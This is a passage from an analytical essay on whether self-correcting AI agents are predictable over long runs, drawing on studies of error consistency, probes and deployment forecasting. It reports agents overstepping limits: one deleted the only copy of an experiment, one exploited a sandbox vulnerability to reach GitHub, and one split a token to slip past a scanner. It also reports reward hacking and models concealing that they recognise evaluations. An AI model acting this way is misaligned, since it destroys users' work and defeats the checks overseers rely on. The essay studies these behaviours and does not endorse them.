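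The same calculation gives the opposite result for the ten models together. It predicts 34 percent success on long tasks, but they averaged 50.5 percent. Correlated errors also would not by themselves make success fall faster, because they leave more runs without any errors. If each of two steps fails 10 percent of the time, both succeed in 81 percent of runs when the failures are independent and in 90 percent when they always coincide. A steeper decline could mean that long tasks have harder steps, or that runs reached the harness's limit of 120,000 input tokens.

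The step labels in *Locating Hidden Failures* are more direct evidence that errors cluster. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software repair and 5.3 percent in command-line work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 percent. Some of this clustering would appear even if errors never caused further errors, because hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout.

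An agent can also make sensible moves for a long time without repairing an earlier error, so a correct step after a wrong one is not necessarily a recovery. If it were, these rates would put 89 to 95 percent of runs on track in the two-state model, but agents solved only 46 percent. About 84 percent of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct.

### Damage in successful runs

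An agent can solve its task and still cause permanent damage. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures* found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and still solved its task. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models judged them.

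## Whether self-correction makes long runs predictable

An agent that corrects its mistakes should be easier to predict than one whose mistakes all persist to the end. This follows mathematically for the simple process that loses a tenth of its deviation at each step. Extending the reasoning to language models requires further assumptions, and it works better for some aspects of a run than for others.

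### Four things to predict

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. A forecaster could predict the exact words the agent will write, the path of its actions (which files it opens and in what order), or the outcome (whether the finished program passes its tests). The forecaster could also predict only the distribution of outcomes, such as how many of 1,000 runs will pass.

The exact wording of a long run can't be predicted, because rounding differences alone can make two runs choose different tokens. Error correction doesn't change this, because it brings a run back to a right answer without restoring the sentences the run would otherwise have written.

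Correction can make an agent's path harder to predict even as it makes the outcome easier to predict. An agent that makes no mistakes might deliver a working program in 20 steps, while one that makes a mistake and repairs it might need 45 to do the same, depending on when it notices the mistake.

The distribution of outcomes across many runs can be predictable without any correction. If each run fails independently with a probability of 30 percent, the number of failures in 1,000 runs will be between 272 and 328 about 95 percent of the time, although nobody knows which runs will fail. The argument from self-correction therefore matters most for predicting the outcome of a single run.

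### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent returns from the deviations that typically occur.
2. Disturbances in real use stay within the range that it can correct.
3. Forecasters can identify what it returns to.
4. That target stays the same across contexts and over time.

If all four hold, someone can forecast the coarse result of a long run without following each step. They hold for Newton's method with a positive starting guess.

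The best evidence for premise 1 is that reasoning models recovered from nearly all the errors researchers planted in their reasoning on problems they could solve. But agents repaired only about half of their errors in desktop and web tasks, and recovery under continuous steering was rare. Irreversible errors also accumulate, so a high recovery rate can delay failure without preventing it.

Premise 2 is harder to test because large disturbances may be rare. Suppose one step in 2,000 causes a disturbance large enough to push a run out of its basin. Only 2.5 percent of 50-step test runs would include one, compared with 39 percent of 1,000-step runs. A developer could see nearly perfect correction in short tests and wrongly expect the same in long runs.

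*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the premise. Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent, and separately changed the names and formats that tools used. Most of the 15 models they tested did about as well as before, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. So a change that looks trivial to a person can hurt performance more than a technical fault. The researchers also caution that agents in practice face more kinds of change than the experiments covered.

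OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures.

### Two basins

Even if a run corrects every deviation, a forecaster has to know what it returns to. Suppose the agent decides early on whether to patch an old function or rewrite it, with equal probability, then keeps to its plan and corrects any slips. Some measure of the result ends up near +10 under one plan and near −10 under the other. Within each plan, the variance of that measure is 5.3, the level at which noise and correction balance in the simple process.

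The average over all runs is 0, and each basin's centre is 10 away from it. The total variance is therefore

$$5.3 + 10^2 = 105.3.$$

The choice of basin accounts for 100 of this, or 95 percent. Stronger correction would hardly improve the forecast, since halving the variance within each basin would reduce the total by only 2.5 percent. Knowing the plan would reduce it by 95 percent. Partial knowledge also helps. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to one of the basins, and this probability is accurate, the remaining variance is

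$$400\,p(1-p) + 5.3,$$

which is 41.3 at 90 percent certainty and 9.3 at 99 percent.

Correction does keep early information useful later in a run. In the process without correction, where the variance reaches 1,000 at step 1,000, knowing the exact position at step 50 still leaves a variance of 950. In the two-basin process, knowing the basin at step 50 leaves a variance of 5.3. If the border between the basins is at 0, fewer than 1 percent of runs cross it through ordinary noise in 1,000 steps. A self-correcting agent therefore becomes predictable only once someone can tell which basin it is in.

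Even when a task has a clear specification, several targets can fit the agent's behaviour. An agent that has always produced working programs might be returning to "the program works" or to "the tests pass", and the two differ once it can edit the tests. Running the agent many times can reveal clusters of outcomes, but as with the debates between models, similar endings don't prove that disturbed runs return to them.

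### A stable wrong goal

One failure OpenAI observed shows what can happen when an agent reliably returns to the wrong target. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in the fewest steps. It was supposed to post results only to Slack, the company's chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public site GitHub. When its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, blocked access to the site, the model searched for about an hour until it found a vulnerability, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

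In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never received the whole token.

In both cases a safety barrier, like a broken tool, pushed the run away from its target, and the model found a way back. Anyone who knew the target could have forecast the result, and greater persistence made that result more certain. A run can therefore be as predictable as the argument claims and still do harm.

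### Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail consistently, as they would if they pursued a wrong goal, or inconsistently. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

For a numerical result, the bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and the variance measures how far single results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, summed over a set of questions $i$:

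$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its average result is correct. The table applies the definition to the two-basin example, taking +10 as the correct result.

| Where runs end | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always near +10 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 100% |
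| Near +10 or −10, equally often | 100 | 105.3 | 205.3 | 51% |
| Always near −10 | 400 | 5.3 | 405.3 | 1.3% |

An agent that is always near the right result is as easy to forecast as one that is always near a particular wrong one, but their error-incoherence scores are at opposite ends of the scale. The score therefore describes the makeup of a model's errors, not how hard the model is to predict.

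Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench and questions about the models' attitudes to things like being shut down. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions, one set per prompt, and took three samples with each. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, and a version based on squared errors gave the same pattern.

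The Anthropic hot mess paper grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* starts from this main comparison and argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined.

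In a second comparison, Hägele and colleagues split a model's responses to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions. The difficulty of the question can't explain this result, because both halves contain responses to the same questions. But the result doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, since a model might reason for longer in the samples where its reasoning doesn't clearly favor either of two answers.

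### Why the share of variance can rise while errors fall

On SWE-bench, the score for each test of the finished program is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes in a share $p$ of runs, the two parts of the error are

$$\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}} = 1-p.$$

For a single test, the variance divided by the total error is exactly $p$, so error-incoherence equals the pass rate. When a model improves from 50 to 90 percent on a test, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 90 percent. But its results become easier to forecast, because their variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

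This arithmetic doesn't explain the result for longer runs, because the average scores of the two halves were similar. Suppose a model faces two tests. If it always passes one and always fails the other, its average score is 50 percent and none of the error is variance. If it passes each test half the time, its average is still 50 percent, but half of the error is variance. A higher share of variance at the same average score therefore means that more of the failures occur on tests the model sometimes passes. On those tests, a forecaster can't say how a single run will end, but running the agent again may help.

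### Model size, reasoning budgets and averaging

Larger models made fewer errors in these experiments, but how the balance of bias and variance changed with size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest it stayed level or rose, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Where error-incoherence rose, variance fell more slowly than bias. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.06 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, its total error falls by two thirds, but variance's share of that error rises from 40 to 63 percent.

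Hägele and colleagues studied a synthetic task that comes closer to a long run. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then ran each model on its own outputs for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. A model that corrected its errors perfectly would reach the same point from every start. Instead, error-incoherence rose during the runs, although it eventually levelled off in the smaller models. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models were trained only on the optimizer's steps, never on their own mistakes, so the task provides little evidence about models that have learned to recover from mistakes.

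Giving models a larger reasoning budget raised their accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all but Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps the models backtrack and correct errors, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work. Error-incoherence differed much more between naturally short and naturally long responses to the same question.

An appendix to the study uses the frequency of the word "Wait" in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to the length of the text, as a proxy for correction. On GPQA, this frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, a higher frequency was associated with higher error-incoherence at every model size, perhaps because of overcautious rechecking. Models also write "wait" when they recheck correct steps, so the count measures hesitation more than repair. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether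 runs that correct their errors are more consistent.

Averaging over several attempts had a clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging 32 answers reduces the total error by nearly half and variance's share of it from 50 to 3 percent. An agent can rarely use this method for its actions, because an action such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance in a similar way, but averaging is the only one they tested directly.

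### Objections to the conclusions

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that much of this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". By the paper's measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would be highly incoherent, but its low error wouldn't show that it can't pursue a goal. RobertM also notes that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In the optimizer task, the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is a poor stand-in for a wrong goal.

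One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and proposed the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence". The author also wrote that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated, which matters at least as much for a long run.

RobertM also objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal of their own. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, answered that such a model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is right by definition, but researchers can't measure that bias without samples from situations in which the model acts on the hidden goal. If the model behaves well in every test, the measured bias will be low.

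### How consistent agents are

The consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues is closer to what a forecaster needs. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

This consistency measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent whose success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent goes from 0 to 0.64, so it becomes more consistent by this measure while its error-incoherence also rises.

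Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They tested models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and newer models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. With only five attempts, the formula also somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

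Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so much of the variation presumably came from sources such as rounding. A tiny numerical difference can evidently change whether an agent completes a task, not just how it words its messages. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

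The agents' paths were partly predictable. Agents used similar types of action from run to run but in varying order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". For example, one run might search, read, edit and test, while another reads, searches, edits and tests. These runs agree completely on the measure that compares how often each action occurs, but score 0.5 on the measure that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. The amount of computation also varied greatly, and for most models it became less predictable on harder tasks.

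An agent whose outcomes vary may still be useful if it can identify the runs that went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. But an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help anyone find the failures. Newer models were generally better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Because the agents give these ratings after a run ends, the ratings can help a user decide whether to check the result, but not whether to start the run.

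Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose considerably. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one agent program per benchmark, and a different program might give other results. They also stress that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user doesn't share.

### Forecasts from hidden states

In the two-basin example, the most valuable information is which basin a run has entered. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for similar information in the activations of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, running as coding agents. They recorded 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks and tested every version of the program the agents produced. They then trained probes to predict from the residual stream whether the current version would pass its tests.

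The best probe for Qwen reached an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passing case than to a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on one benchmark still worked on the other, with somewhat lower AUCs. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

Other probes predicted whether the program would pass after a given number of further steps. The table shows approximate results for the best layer of Laguna-XS.2 on two versions of SWE-bench.

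| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the models represent programs they have not yet written. At least part of the result has simpler explanations. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program ten steps later is often the same as the current one, and a probe that detects current correctness will also appear to predict future correctness. A probe might also recognise that a task is easy. Difficulty doesn't change during a run, which would fit with accuracy levelling off after about 25 steps instead of falling to 0.5. Silva and colleagues found that probes trained on randomly shuffled labels perform at chance, but this can't rule out either explanation.

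The signal can help a forecaster if it adds to what is visible from outside, even if the forecaster doesn't know why it exists or whether the agent uses it. Comparing the probe with a forecast based on the task description and the latest test results would show how much the probe adds. An AUC of 0.55 at 25 steps on SWE-bench Verified is of little use for deciding whether to stop a single run.

### Forecasting rates instead of runs

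Forecasts of the distribution can do better, since they don't require predicting how any particular run will end. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they compared the forecast rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

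Over three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is the best available evidence for premise 4, because it shows that behaviour measured in one set of contexts can carry over to another. However, part of the correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

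The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's behaviour). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

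These forecasts cover only the next reply, not hundreds of steps. The target an agent corrects toward may also change during a run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent that corrects its deviations but has forgotten an instruction will correct toward a different target than it started with.

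### When a model suspects a test

Premise 4 also fails if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Suppose all test runs end near +10 and all runs in deployment end near −10. The test results will have a variance of 5.3 and almost perfect consistency, but the forecast will be wrong by about 20. More test runs would make the forecaster more confident without correcting the error.

For this to happen, a model has to distinguish tests from real use, and it may do so without showing it in the text. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests indicate that several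 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested biases a forecast only if it changes the model's behaviour and arises at different rates in tests and in real use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. The models looked safer when they were aware of the test, which biases forecasts towards underestimating harm. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, likewise write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

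In simulations that Williams and colleagues built from real conversations, models showed signs of recognising an evaluation about as often as in real ChatGPT traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. The method is harder to apply to long agent runs because the simulation has to imitate responses from files, websites and other tools that may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools for OpenAI's internal agents, but still describe realistic tool use as a central challenge.
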